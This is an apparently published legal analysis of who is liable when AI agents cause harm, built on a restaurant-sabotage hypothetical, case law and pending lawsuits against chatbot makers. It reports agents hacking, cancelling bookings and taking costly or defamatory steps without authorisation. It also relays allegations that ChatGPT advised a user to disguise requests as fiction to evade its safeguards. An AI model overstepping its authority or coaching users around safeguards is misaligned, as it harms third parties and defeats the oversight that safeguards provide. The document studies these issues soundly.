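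Krook nevertheless sees a large gap in the law. Krook examines whether the user, the agent, the developer and the hired worker would be liable in each of five scenarios, including one where an agent commits crimes without being asked and one where nobody can identify the user. Of the 20 outcomes, Krook finds that the party is clearly liable in one and not liable in nine, while the other ten depend on knowledge, intent or negligence.

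The count makes the gap look larger than it is. Five of the nine concern the agent itself, whose immunity matters little if the user goes to prison. The unidentified user is a problem of detection, as with a burglar who leaves no fingerprints. Only the user who deliberately orders a crime is clearly liable. The paper argues more convincingly for a gap where the agent commits a crime without being asked to.

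Krook also goes too far in blaming users for an agent's additional crimes. Suppose the agent in version A cancels the bookings and also steals the rival's customer records. Krook would ask whether the owner foresaw this as a possible outcome, using a test for human accomplices from a 1985 case. The UK Supreme Court rejected that test in Jogee (2016), holding that foresight is only evidence from which a jury may infer intention.

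To close the gap, Krook proposes strict liability for users where the risk is common knowledge. One model is the Animals Act 1971, which makes the keepers of some animals pay for the damage the animals do. The user would be the keeper, and an agent without safeguards might count as a dangerous species. But the Act provides compensation rather than punishment. Under it, a tiger's keeper is liable even if the tiger has never hurt anyone, while a dog's keeper is generally liable only if they knew of the trait that made the dog dangerous. Krook's version depends on the user's knowledge, so it would not help when a previously harmless agent does something criminal for the first time.

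The Dangerous Dogs Act 1991 is a closer criminal parallel, because an owner can be guilty under it when a dog is dangerously out of control, even if the owner intended no harm. A similar rule for agents could make the restaurant owner a criminal in version C. It would add little in version A, just as the Act adds little when a man sets his dog on a neighbour, which is already assault.

Krook's other proposal, an offence of knowingly bypassing a model's safeguards, targets deliberate misuse more directly. It could cover users who stop short of an attempt. Krook acknowledges that it could also burden people who bypass safeguards for research. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by requiring a criminal purpose. The offence would not cover a user whose agent complies at the first request, as most of the models in the die-roll experiments did, because that user has not bypassed any safeguards.

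## When must the user, or the user's employer, pay for the harm?

A user who deliberately harms someone through an AI agent must normally compensate the victim, as if the user had done it by hand. If the user was doing their job at the time, the employer may have to pay as well. Version B is again the harder case, because the rival must show that the break-in was the owner's act even though the agent chose it.

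### The user's own wrong

A user who orders an agent to cause harm commits the tort, and the agent is only the means. In version A, the rival does not have to show that the agent intended anything, because the owner intended the harm. Ayres and Balkin warn in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that rules based on intention could let people escape liability for harm done by programs that have no intentions. They prefer objective standards, which do not depend on anyone's state of mind. Their warning matters most in version C, where no human wanted the cancellations either.

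The same reasoning covers lies. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, imagine someone who tells an agent to publish 100,000 posts falsely calling one American politician a paid puppet of Russia and 100,000 more falsely calling another a paid operative for China. An American politician who sues for defamation must prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. This user made up the claims and so knew they were false, and it does not matter that the agent wrote the posts.

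In the United States, the rival in version A could sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which a prosecutor would also use. The Act lets victims sue if their losses reach 5,000 dollars within a year. Those losses include repair costs and any revenue lost because service was interrupted. The owner might argue that the reservation system never stopped working, so the 40,000 dollars do not count. To avoid that argument, the rival could also sue for intentional interference with its business relationships, a tort that most states recognise.

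In version B, the owner wanted the rival to lose money but did not choose the break-in. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) links the usual focus on the user to the user's control over the AI. For example, someone who has ChatGPT draft a contract can correct the draft, so a court will probably hold that person liable for its errors. This reasoning is weaker when an agent works unseen, because the user may only seem to be in control.

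The rival could argue instead that the owner was negligent. Krook thinks negligence is hard to apply to users, since an agent may make hundreds of decisions after a single prompt, but accepts that a user can foresee the steps a task requires. Emptying a rival's tables does not require a break-in, but an owner who rules out no methods should not be surprised by one. The bigger obstacle is that courts are reluctant to award damages for carelessness that causes only financial loss.

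### Authority and ratification

Agency law, which governs people who act for others, is another possible basis for holding the owner liable for the break-in. It can make a principal, the person for whom a human agent acts, liable for the agent's torts. According to *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026), the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, applies this liability to torts that fall within the agent's actual authority or that the principal ratifies.

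Actual authority comes from what the principal tells the agent. Frankfurt Kurnit suggests that a user's commands, settings and permission toggles could all be evidence of it. Authority can also be implied. The 2025 version of *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* says that an agent with something urgent to send and no instructions on how probably has implied authority to pay for an expensive courier.

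An instruction authorizes only what the agent could reasonably have believed the principal wanted. An employee whose boss says "fill our restaurant by any means" could not reasonably take that as permission to hack. "Empty our rival's tables by any means" is a much more sinister order, and an employee might well conclude that the boss would welcome hacking. If the agent is software, a court would presumably have to ask how a reasonable person would have understood the order, since it is doubtful that a program believes anything.

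Apparent authority exists when something the principal did leads a third party to reasonably believe that the agent has authority. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* gives the example of a bar manager who tells a drinks distributor that she can agree to stock new products. The distributor can reasonably believe her because the bar made her its manager, and distributors expect managers to place orders. Her word alone would not be enough. An AI agent's claim to be authorised should likewise count for little unless the user or deployer has done something to support it.

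This doctrine helps people who dealt with the agent and trusted it, so it does not help the rival, who never dealt with the owner's agent. A customer deceived by a company's chatbot has a much stronger claim. Frankfurt Kurnit describes a Canadian case in which an airline argued that its chatbot, which had misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares, was a "separate legal entity". The tribunal rejected the argument and held the airline responsible for the information on its website.

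Ratification can make a principal liable after the event. Frankfurt Kurnit explains that a principal who knowingly accepts the benefits of an unauthorised act may be treated as having authorised it. If the owner in version C learns that the agent has cancelled the rival's bookings, but leaves them cancelled and seats the stranded diners, the owner might be liable to the rival, though this would not make the owner guilty of the break-in. By contrast, the Australian whose agent removed a stranger from a gym waiting list asked it to put the person back.

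All of this assumes that agency law applies to software, which it probably does not at present. According to the Restatement, "computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them", and cannot be agents in the legal sense. Kolt calls this the apparent consensus but lists scholars who disagree, and notes that the Restatement's words "at present" leave room for change. Kolt uses agency law to think about AI agents, without claiming that it already governs them.

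The rules that make employers liable for their employees may not extend to AI agents, because that liability normally depends on the employee having committed a tort, and whether software can commit one is disputed. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) notes that when a human agent follows harmful instructions to the letter, the victim can sue both the agent and the principal. If the agent is an AI, only the principal, of the two, can pay damages.

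Agency law could also reward careless operators, because a principal's liability often depends on how much control the principal has over the agent. Kolt, quoting the legal scholar Matthew Oliver, warns that operators might escape liability by failing to control their programs. Desai and Riedl prefer to use agency law to identify problems for engineers to solve, for example by limiting what an agent can do through the interfaces that connect it to other software.

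In version A, the rival needs only the instrument theory, which is simpler than agency law. Agency law is more useful in version B, where the scope of an order matters, and in version C if the owner keeps the benefit.

### When an employee misuses the company's agent

Suppose the restaurant belongs to a company, and its marketing manager tells the company's AI agent to email diners false stories about food poisoning at the rival. The manager is personally liable. The company may also be liable for the manager's tort, rather than for anything the software did, even if its directors knew nothing about the emails, because employers are vicariously liable for torts that employees commit in the course of their work.

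An employer can be liable when an employee harms a competitor, because doing so can count as part of the job. In Limpus v London General Omnibus Company (1862), a bus driver pulled across the road to block a rival company's bus and overturned it. His employer had told its drivers not to obstruct other buses, but it still had to pay because he was doing his job, though in a forbidden way. A company may therefore be liable when an employee misuses its AI agent to win business, even if it told staff not to misuse the agent.

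An employer can be liable for an employee's fraud even when the employer gains nothing from it. In Lloyd v Grace, Smith & Co (1912), a law firm's clerk tricked a client into signing over her property to him. The firm was liable because it had put the clerk in a position to deal with clients. The same reasoning should apply when a bank adviser uses the bank's AI agent to cheat customers.

An employer is less likely to be vicariously liable when an employee acts on a private grudge. An employee of the supermarket chain Morrisons published the payroll data of almost 100,000 colleagues because he was angry about a disciplinary matter. In 2020, the UK Supreme Court held that Morrisons was not vicariously liable, although his job had given him access to the data. Under American law, an employer is similarly not vicariously liable when an employee acts independently and does not intend to serve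 any purpose of the employer. If the marketing manager used the company's agent to harass a former partner, the company would probably not be vicariously liable in either country.

A company might still be liable for its own negligence. Kolt cites a separate rule in the Restatement that covers harm caused by a principal's negligence in "selecting, training, retaining, supervising, or otherwise controlling the agent". The rule concerns human agents, but Kolt thinks lawmakers could create a comparable one for companies that design, deploy and supervise AI agents. Ordinary negligence law may already apply to much of the same conduct. Frankfurt Kurnit expects American courts to look at how a company chose its vendor, tested the agent, monitored its output and responded to incidents.

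A company would be in a weak position if it let every employee send unlimited messages through its agent, kept no records and ignored a complaint from the former partner. It would have a good defence if it had limited each employee's access and acted on the complaint. The victim must also show that the harm was foreseeable, though Kolt doubts that this requirement suits systems whose behaviour is so hard to predict. In this example, however, the unpredictable behaviour is the employee's, and employers have always had to consider that some employees will abuse their access.

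A rival with purely financial losses has a stronger claim through vicarious liability than through negligent supervision. If the marketing manager sabotages the rival to win business, the rival can hold the company vicariously liable for the manager's intentional tort. If the rival can prove only that the company supervised its agent badly, the claim may fail, because courts are usually reluctant to compensate financial losses caused by carelessness.

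### What English law offers

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's Legal Statement of July 2026 is the most detailed account of how English tort law applies to AI, but it does not bind any court. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the Statement sees "no conceptual reason" why negligence could not cover harm from AI failures. Whittaker, who belonged to the expert group behind the Statement, writes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that, in the Statement's view, a careless user would probably be liable for foreseeable harm.

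The drafters concluded that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI tool, because the tool is not a person. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* adds that an employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who uses one. The marketing manager's employer is therefore liable for the manager's use of the tool.

A few organisations owe stricter duties that they cannot delegate. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* gives the Statement's example of a National Health Service trust that uses another company's diagnostic tool. If a fault in the tool harms a patient, the trust could be liable despite having taken all reasonable steps, and would then have to seek a contribution from the developer. Employers owe their staff a similar duty to provide a safe system of work, but the restaurant owes no such duty to its rival.

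The Statement leaves out deliberate harm and also the economic torts, which protect businesses against deliberate interference, so the rival in versions A and B has to rely on other law. English law has long helped traders in this position. In Tarleton v M'Gawley (1793), the master of a trading ship off West Africa fired a cannon at a canoe to stop local people trading with a rival ship, and the rival ship's owners could sue him.

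The modern version of that tort is called causing loss by unlawful means. Since a House of Lords decision in 2007, it has generally required the defendant to have wronged a third party in a way that interferes with that party's freedom to deal with the claimant. An agent that sends diners fake cancellation notices in the rival's name fits this requirement well, because it deceives the diners. Deleting the bookings directly from the rival's computer fits less well, because it wrongs the rival itself. The rival might then rely on trespass to goods, but how far that tort protects data is unsettled.

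Two people who planned the break-in together could be liable for conspiracy to injure the rival by unlawful means, and the hacking offence could count as the unlawful means. As in criminal law, an owner who acts alone with an AI agent is not liable for conspiracy, but that matters less if the rival can sue for another tort.

English law is clearer about lies and harassment. The UKJT Statement focuses on non-deliberate harm but also discusses deceit. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) explains that a developer or user could be liable for a chatbot's false statement if they intended it or were reckless about its truth, and also intended someone to believe it. A&O Shearman adds that no human has to review each statement, provided humans were sufficiently involved in the system's parameters, objectives or deployment. A shopkeeper who tells an AI sales agent to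 promise customers anything, true or false, should therefore be liable for its lies even without reading them. A victim of deceit can recover all the losses that flow directly from the fraud, even unforeseeable ones.

Mishcon de Reya reports that, for defamation, the drafters asked whether a person "participated in, or authorised" the publication. A user who orders false posts about a named person has authorised them. A victim of harassment can claim damages for anxiety as well as financial loss. As in a prosecution, the victim need only show that the defendant ought to have known the conduct amounted to harassment.

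### Contracts and the people outside them

The companies behind an agent use contracts to decide who bears a loss. A usage policy bars the user from activities such as hacking or fraud and lets the company close the account of anyone who breaks the policy. A disclaimer or liability cap limits what the company must pay its customer. An indemnity is a promise to reimburse someone for a loss, such as damages they must pay a third party.

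Suppose a court orders the deployer to pay the rival $40,000, and the owner has promised to indemnify the deployer for claims arising from misuse. The deployer pays the rival, then claims the money from the owner. If the owner is bankrupt, the deployer bears the loss. The contract cannot force the rival to pursue the owner instead, because the rival never agreed to it. Frankfurt Kurnit notes that contracts between businesses and AI vendors do not bind consumers or regulators either.

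Bargaining power affects who bears the loss. According to Frankfurt Kurnit, businesses can ask vendors for indemnities against malfunctions and unauthorised autonomous conduct, while vendors try to cap their liability and require customers to keep a human in the loop. A&O Shearman describes a "squeezed middle" of companies that build applications on other companies' models. Their customers may reject a disclaimer, while the model's developer refuses to give an indemnity.

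An indemnity for deliberate misuse would normally require the user to reimburse the company. A user who negotiated the reverse would struggle to enforce it, because courts generally refuse to make anyone reimburse a person for a deliberate crime.

Notices can sometimes affect people who never signed a contract. A&O Shearman reports that the UK drafters thought a provider is less likely to be responsible for a careless misstatement if it clearly labels output as AI-generated and says it has not reviewed that output. Such a notice changes what readers can reasonably rely on. It would not help the owner in version A, because the rival did not rely on anything the agent told it.

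### Did the user approve the harmful step?

Yao proposes a method for dividing liability between users and companies when an agent chooses how to carry out a task. The method draws on philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people plan together, but its legal content comes mainly from American tort and agency law. Courts would use the agent's log, a timestamped record of instructions, actions and approvals, to classify the step that caused the harm.

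Yao distinguishes three kinds of interaction. If the user controls the system step by step, it is a tool, and ordinary product law applies to any defects. If the agent abandons the user's goal for one of its own, Yao would free the user from liability and hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design. The third kind, joint planning, falls between these. Often the user sets the goal and the agent chooses the means, but sometimes the AI gives advice and a human carries it out, as when a lawyer files a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT invented.

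When the agent chooses the means, Yao borrows the rule for independent contractors. Under that rule, someone who hires a contractor and specifies only the result is generally not liable for the contractor's wrongful methods. Yao would hold a user liable for a harmful method only if the user controlled or knowingly approved it. Otherwise, Yao would hold the developer or deployer liable for letting the agent take such a step without asking. In Yao's view, the man who wanted to speak at Davos, and ended up paying almost 4,000 euros to attend, had not authorised his agent to agree to the sponsorship.

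Yao would require agents to describe any high-risk action and obtain approval before taking it. High-risk actions include those that are irreversible, affect third parties or have serious financial or legal consequences. A user who knowingly switches to an autonomous mode bears more of the blame, but the company keeps some of it. Yao discusses a coding agent that published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its work. The agent's operator had given it broad freedom and did not read the post before the agent published it. Yao would ask how much freedom the operator knowingly gave and whether the operator ignored warning signs, but thinks the company might still bear most of the liability for allowing publication without review.

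Yao sorts cases by asking four questions about the log. Applied to the restaurant, they give these answers:

| Question | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Did the user set an overall goal? | Yes, to cancel the bookings | Yes, to empty the rival's tables |
| Do the logged steps connect that goal to the break-in? | Yes | Yes |
| Was the break-in within the permissions the user gave? | Yes, the owner supplied the password | Arguable, since "by any means" excludes nothing |
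| Did the agent take a high-risk step without confirmation? | No, the owner ordered that step | Yes |

In Version A, the owner is clearly liable, whether a court calls the agent a tool or a partner, because the owner chose the method as well as the goal. The rival would struggle to blame the deployer for leaving out an approval request, because the owner would probably have clicked "yes".

Version B shows a weakness in Yao's method. The break-in serves the owner's goal, so the method treats it as a means the agent chose and applies the contractor rule. Unless "by any means" counts as knowing approval, most of the liability could move to the developer or deployer, and the owner who wanted the rival to suffer would benefit from not asking how the agent would do it. Yao developed the rule for harmless goals, such as getting a speaking slot. Courts could limit it to such goals and hold that a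 user who sets out to injure someone accepts the risk of the agent's methods.

Approval requests would help more, because an owner who had to approve the break-in first could either refuse and prevent the harm, or agree and lose the protection of the contractor rule. Yao acknowledges that users may get used to clicking through such requests and that nobody has tested the method against real court decisions.

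The method also needs a reliable log, which the company facing the claim often controls. If records are missing or altered, Yao would let courts draw conclusions against whoever was responsible for keeping them. English courts may be able to do something similar, since A&O Shearman reports that they can treat a claimant's evidence more generously when the defendant's failure to keep records caused the uncertainty. Either approach could also count against a restaurant owner who ran the agent on a private computer and wiped its history.

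## When is the developer liable for failing to prevent misuse?

A restaurant owner who loses in court may be unable to pay, so the rival in version A would also consider suing the developer. American law allows such claims under negligence and product liability, but the rival's would probably fail because its loss is purely financial. A victim with a broken arm or ruined property has a better chance, particularly if the developer left out a cheap safeguard against a crime it had good reason to expect.

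### A duty to control someone else

A negligence claimant must first prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, and it is unclear whether a developer owes one when the user chose the harm. American courts start from the rule that nobody has to stop another adult from doing wrong, and the English rule is much the same. Under this rule, a café customer who overhears strangers planning a burglary has no duty to intervene.

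A special relationship with the wrongdoer or the victim can create a duty. In Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California (1976), a patient told his psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman. Nobody warned her, and he killed her. California's Supreme Court held that a therapist in that position must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. In Thompson v. County of Alameda (1980), a county released a young offender who had threatened to kill a child in his neighbourhood. The same court held that the county had no duty to warn anyone, because the offender had not said which child.

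No special relationship is necessary if the defendant created the danger. In Weirum v. RKO General (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered a prize to the first listener to reach a travelling disc jockey. Two teenagers racing to find him forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The station was liable because its contest had created the risk.

An AI company's liability depends largely on which of these it resembles. A company that does not report a user to the police is like the café customer, unless a court sees it as a kind of therapist. A company whose agent logs in to the rival's system and cancels the bookings is closer to the radio station, because its own product carries out the harmful act, often on its own computers.

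Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, treats the developer's duty as the easy part of the claim. Herbosch says developers must make reliable software and tell users how to use it safely, but compares these duties to those that sellers owe their customers, and the rival is not a customer. An agent that cancels bookings on request is also reliable from the owner's point of view.

Courts have reached different conclusions in two cases about phone apps. In Modisette v. Apple (2018), a driver using FaceTime hit a family's car and killed their five-year-old daughter. The parents argued that Apple should have locked the app at driving speeds, but a California appeals court held that Apple owed them no such duty. In Maynard v. Snapchat (2022), a driver allegedly sped so that she could record her speed with a Snapchat filter. Georgia's Supreme Court held that a user's deliberate misuse does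 not by itself end a maker's duty to design against foreseeable risks. Neither driver wanted to hurt anyone, so a court could treat the restaurant owner's sabotage differently.

### Handing a tool to a dangerous person

Negligent entrustment, a narrower route to liability, applies to someone who supplies a thing to a person they know, or have reason to know, is likely to use it dangerously. The usual example is lending a car to someone who is drunk. In Kitchen v. K-Mart (1997), a store sold a rifle to a man who had been drinking heavily, and he shot his former girlfriend with it. Florida's Supreme Court held that a seller can be liable for negligent entrustment.

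To be liable, the developer must know about the particular customer. In Hamilton v. Beretta (2001), New York's highest court rejected a similar claim against gun manufacturers because the victims had not shown that the manufacturers knew, or had reason to know, which distributors were supplying the criminal market. A developer that knows only that some of its millions of users are criminals is in the same position as those manufacturers. If its staff have read the restaurant owner's earlier attempts to sabotage competitors and renew the owner's subscription anyway, its position is closer to the store's.

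The doctrine developed around physical things such as cars and guns, so a court would have to extend it to cover an online service. The extension seems modest, because closing an account is easier than taking back a gun, and a company that can do so at any time has less excuse for leaving the account open.

### What victims of violent users allege

The suits now testing these duties concern chatbots that talked to people who then caused the harm themselves. OpenAI both develops and deploys ChatGPT, so these suits also do not separate the developer's role from the deployer's.

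The largest group of lawsuits arises from a mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and brother at home and six people at a school, then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025, but she opened another, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The law firm Edelson (2026) filed seven suits in a California federal court in April, with claims including negligence, product liability, and aiding and abetting. Dozens more followed, and British Columbia has also sued.

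According to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Canadian police, but that the company's global affairs team overruled them. Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs in one suit also claim anyone could get around the ban by following OpenAI's published guidance. If the plaintiffs prove this, the case would resemble negligent entrustment more than a failure to call the police.

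OpenAI denies that it had a duty to warn. In a motion to dismiss that became public on 7 December, it argued that it is not in the position of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). This distinction closely follows Tarasoff and Thompson. It is a stronger defence against the claim that OpenAI should have warned the police than against the claim that ChatGPT itself helped the shooter prepare. OpenAI has also argued that the cases belong in British Columbia, whose courts are "best suited" to decide questions of its law (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). If that argument succeeds, the Californian precedents may matter much less.

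OpenAI adds that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. These numbers help OpenAI on the question of breach because they show that a safeguard was working. They may hurt it on the question of knowledge, since each refusal was also a warning sign, though an automatic refusal does not prove that any employee saw the request. The plaintiffs accuse ChatGPT of much worse than failing to refuse. According to The Canadian Press, Mother Jones has reported that ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar to present her scenarios as fiction to get past its safeguards.

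In December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of most of the chat logs in these cases, with limits on passages such as those about making weapons. Her ruling did not decide any of these issues, and no ruling on OpenAI's liability had followed when the motion became public.

Other suits are also at an early stage:

- **Florida State University shooting, April 2025.** A woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the claim, arguing that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.
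- **Killing of Suzanne Adams.** Her estate alleges that ChatGPT fed her son's delusions until he killed her. Collins, O’Brien and Ortutay (2025) quote its description of her as "an innocent third party who never used ChatGPT". Daily Journal (2026) reports that a federal judge refused in April to pause a separate suit over the son's suicide while the state case about the killing continued.
- **Stalking in California.** A woman alleges that OpenAI ignored the danger from her former boyfriend. A judge ordered the company to keep his account blocked for the time being, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. That is an interim measure and does not establish that OpenAI did anything wrong.

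### How much care is reasonable?

If there is a duty, the claimant must show that the developer did less than a reasonable developer would have done. Judges often explain this with a formula from United States v. Carroll Towing (1947), in which Judge Learned Hand suggested that leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. If the precaution would only reduce the risk, the right-hand side should count only the harm it would prevent.

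Suppose an agent could demand proof of permission before cancelling bookings in bulk, and this check would cost the developer and its honest customers $1 million a year. If the check prevented 50 attacks a year that each did an average of $40,000 in damage, it would save $2 million, and leaving it out would be negligent. If it prevented only ten, it would save $400,000, and the developer could reasonably do without it.

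Deliberate misuse complicates both sides of the formula. Criminals look for ways around a safeguard, so it may work less well against crime than against accidents. The burden includes refusing legitimate work, such as security testing. But a developer can hardly call hacking unforeseeable when it tests its own models for hacking ability and publishes reports on criminals who have hacked.

The standard of care is less clear. Axios notes that negligence is harder to prove while norms of AI safety are still emerging. The law professor Ryan Calo expects courts to require proof of negligence, but he thinks negligence law can still push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security. Krook expects courts to hold developers to a stricter standard than ordinary users because developers are experts.

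*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes that compliance with published standards, such as the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), should create a strong presumption of reasonable care, though not a guarantee. The paper cites *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which the court found tugboats without working radios unseaworthy even though few tugboat owners supplied them. The NIST framework is also very general and includes no standard for how often an agent should refuse to use a stolen password.

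Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts treat the goals a developer built into an AI system, the risks the system could predict and the safeguards around it as evidence for judging the humans who made those choices. They would treat the developer as knowing about any danger flagged in the system's own logs. That would help the rival if the deployer or developer had ignored an alert about the owner. It might also lead companies to monitor less, unless courts treated a failure to monitor as negligent in itself.

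Another law professor, Anat Lior, told Axios that a court does not always need to look inside the AI, because an autonomous car running a red light is itself evidence of fault. The inference is weaker for misuse, because even a carefully trained agent sometimes obeys a criminal, and one such failure does not prove that its developer was careless.

### Would the safeguard have made a difference?

The rival has to show that the bookings would probably not have been cancelled if the developer had taken proper care, not just that the agent cancelled them. In version A, the owner already has a working password and could have cancelled the bookings by hand. The developer will argue that if the agent had refused, the owner would have done so in an afternoon. A company has a much stronger case on this point if an unskilled hacker breached it with an agent's help, because the hacker could not have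 done it alone.

The user might also have switched to another agent. According to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), OpenAI emphasizes that Van Rootselaar complained about the newer ChatGPT and wrote that she would use other AI tools. OpenAI says her use of ChatGPT then fell by over 90%. That could help the company argue that its model did not cause the later violence, but the plaintiffs can reply that the model had already helped her by then.

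The civil standard of proof, more likely than not, can produce harsh results. If a missing safeguard would have stopped 40% of attacks like the owner's, the rival recovers nothing. In medical cases, some courts instead use a rule called loss of chance, which compensates a patient for the reduced probability of a good outcome. Under that rule, the rival would recover 40% of its loss, or 16,000 dollars. Herbosch favors wider use of such rules, but courts have mostly limited them to medical cases.

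### When a crime breaks the chain

A developer can also argue that the user's crime was a superseding cause. A Kentucky case, Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & Railroad (1910), shows why the user's intention matters. A railway company spilled gasoline in a street, a man struck a match, and the explosion injured a bystander. The court held that the company could be liable if the man had struck the match carelessly, but not if he had meant to start a fire, because the company had no reason to expect someone to do that deliberately.

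Later courts have put less weight on whether the harm came from a crime and more on whether the risk of that crime was what made the defendant's conduct careless. A Virginia case, Hines v. Garrett (1921), already took this approach. A train carried a young woman past her stop, and the conductor had her walk back through an area known for dangerous strangers, where she was raped. The railway was liable because the risk of such an attack made it careless to send her there.

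This reasoning favours the victim whenever the complaint is about a missing safeguard against misuse, because the defendant can't easily argue that the misuse was unforeseeable. But it applies only once a court has accepted that the defendant had a duty to provide the safeguard, so a defendant who loses on causation may still win on duty.

Herbosch doubts that intervening acts by others will often protect AI developers from liability, and relies on the idea of "enabling torts", under which it can be negligent to make someone else's wrong possible. The argument concerns careless deployers, such as a driver who trusts a semi-autonomous car too much, and needs a further step to cover criminal misuse. Some scholars object to enabling torts altogether because they make one person pay for another's misconduct.

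Mukherjee and Chang would not hold a developer liable when a user deliberately gets round robust and reasonable safeguards, because they would treat that as an unforeseeable act. They add that this defence is not absolute, because makers must design against reasonably foreseeable misuse. In their example of a developer at fault, "brittle" safeguards fail under predictable conditions, but the user's instruction is harmless. They do not work through a case that combines brittle safeguards with a criminal user. On their principles, the developer should share the liability if the crime was foreseeable.

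Krook thinks a developer who blames a jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat a model's safeguards) would have to prove who the user was, that the user jailbroke the model, and possibly that its safeguards were sufficient. The last two requirements make sense, but requiring the user's identity seems harder to justify if the logs show what the user did.

If both the user and the developer are liable, the court has to divide the loss between them. Yao is right that foreseeability does not determine their shares, because the harm may have been foreseeable to both. A jury would probably put most of the blame on someone who intended the harm, but the victim may still be able to collect the full amount from the developer. The Restatement (Third) of Torts recommends that a defendant who failed to protect someone against the specific risk of an intentional wrong be liable for the wrongdoer's share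 as well as its own. States differ on this, which matters a great deal when the user is bankrupt.

### When the loss is only money

Courts are reluctant to award compensation for purely financial losses in negligence cases, partly because such losses can spread without limit. After a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes, local businesses sued the gas company for lost income. California's Supreme Court rejected their claims in Southern California Gas Leak Cases (2019) because the businesses had suffered no personal injury or property damage.

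In one of the best-known exceptions, J'Aire v. Gregory (1979), the same court let an airport restaurant sue a contractor for lost profits although it had no contract with him. The contractor had taken too long to renovate the restaurant's premises. The work was specifically for that restaurant, so he knew exactly whom a delay would hurt. A developer has no such connection with the rival, and probably had never heard of it.

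The result can look arbitrary. Suppose the stolen password also controls the rival's freezers, and the owner has the agent switch them off, spoiling $40,000 worth of meat. The rival has suffered property damage, so this obstacle largely disappears. The obstacle remains if the agent instead cancels $40,000 worth of bookings. The rival could argue that deleting its booking records damaged its property, but courts disagree about whether data counts as property.

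The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets the rival sue the owner, but it expressly rules out civil claims under the Act for the negligent design of software. Herbosch notes that courts consistently exclude purely financial loss in product liability cases, but only sometimes in negligence cases.

### Is an AI agent a product?

A victim can sue the maker of a defective product without having bought it, but product liability traditionally covers physical goods, which makes software a difficult case. An agent that runs on a company's servers for a monthly fee looks more like a service, and for services the victim usually has to fall back on negligence. (A new European Union directive avoids the argument by counting software as a product.)

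One of the best-known American rulings on AI is in Garcia v. Character Technologies. Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself following months of conversation with chatbots on Character.AI. The company argued that its chatbot was software, not a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. In an *Order* of 21 May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal district judge in Florida, let most of the claims proceed.

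Conway held that the app was a product as far as the claims concerned defects in its design "rather than ideas or expressions within the app" (quoted in Law360, *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). She also held that Garcia had properly alleged a duty of care. Google, which Garcia accused of supplying the underlying model, had to answer a claim as a component maker (AI Laws, *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability*). This matters for agents because the developer in version A also supplies a model for another company's service.

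Courts have reasoned in a similar way about social media. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes claims that target particular features, such as endless scrolling and missing age checks, instead of what other users post. The line between design and expression should be easier to draw for an agent than for a chatbot. The rival is complaining about a login and deleted bookings, and so doesn't have to explain why the complaint is not about words, unlike someone who blames a chatbot for a shooting.

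Garcia is still a weak precedent. The judge had to assume that the allegations were true, and *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, stresses that she could not yet consider evidence of what Google had done to correct the problems. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). No jury decided whether the app was defective, and no appeals court reviewed the ruling. The victim was also the user, so the case did not involve a crime against a third party.

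### Is a stronger refusal an alternative design?

A claimant who shows that an AI agent counts as a product must still prove that it was defective. Many American courts ask whether the maker could have reduced a foreseeable risk with a reasonable alternative design, and whether omitting that design made the product not reasonably safe. Others ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, and some use both tests. Herbosch observes that the alternative-design test comes close to negligence, although people often call product liability strict.

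Refusal training and programs that screen requests are parts of a product's design, so a version with stronger refusals can in principle count as an alternative design. The claimant can use competing models as evidence that this alternative was feasible, but also has to show that it was safer overall. Anthropic's tests, for example, found that Mythos 5.1 refused more malicious coding requests than Opus 5 but fewer harmful computer-use tasks, so a lawyer could present either model as the safer alternative to the other.

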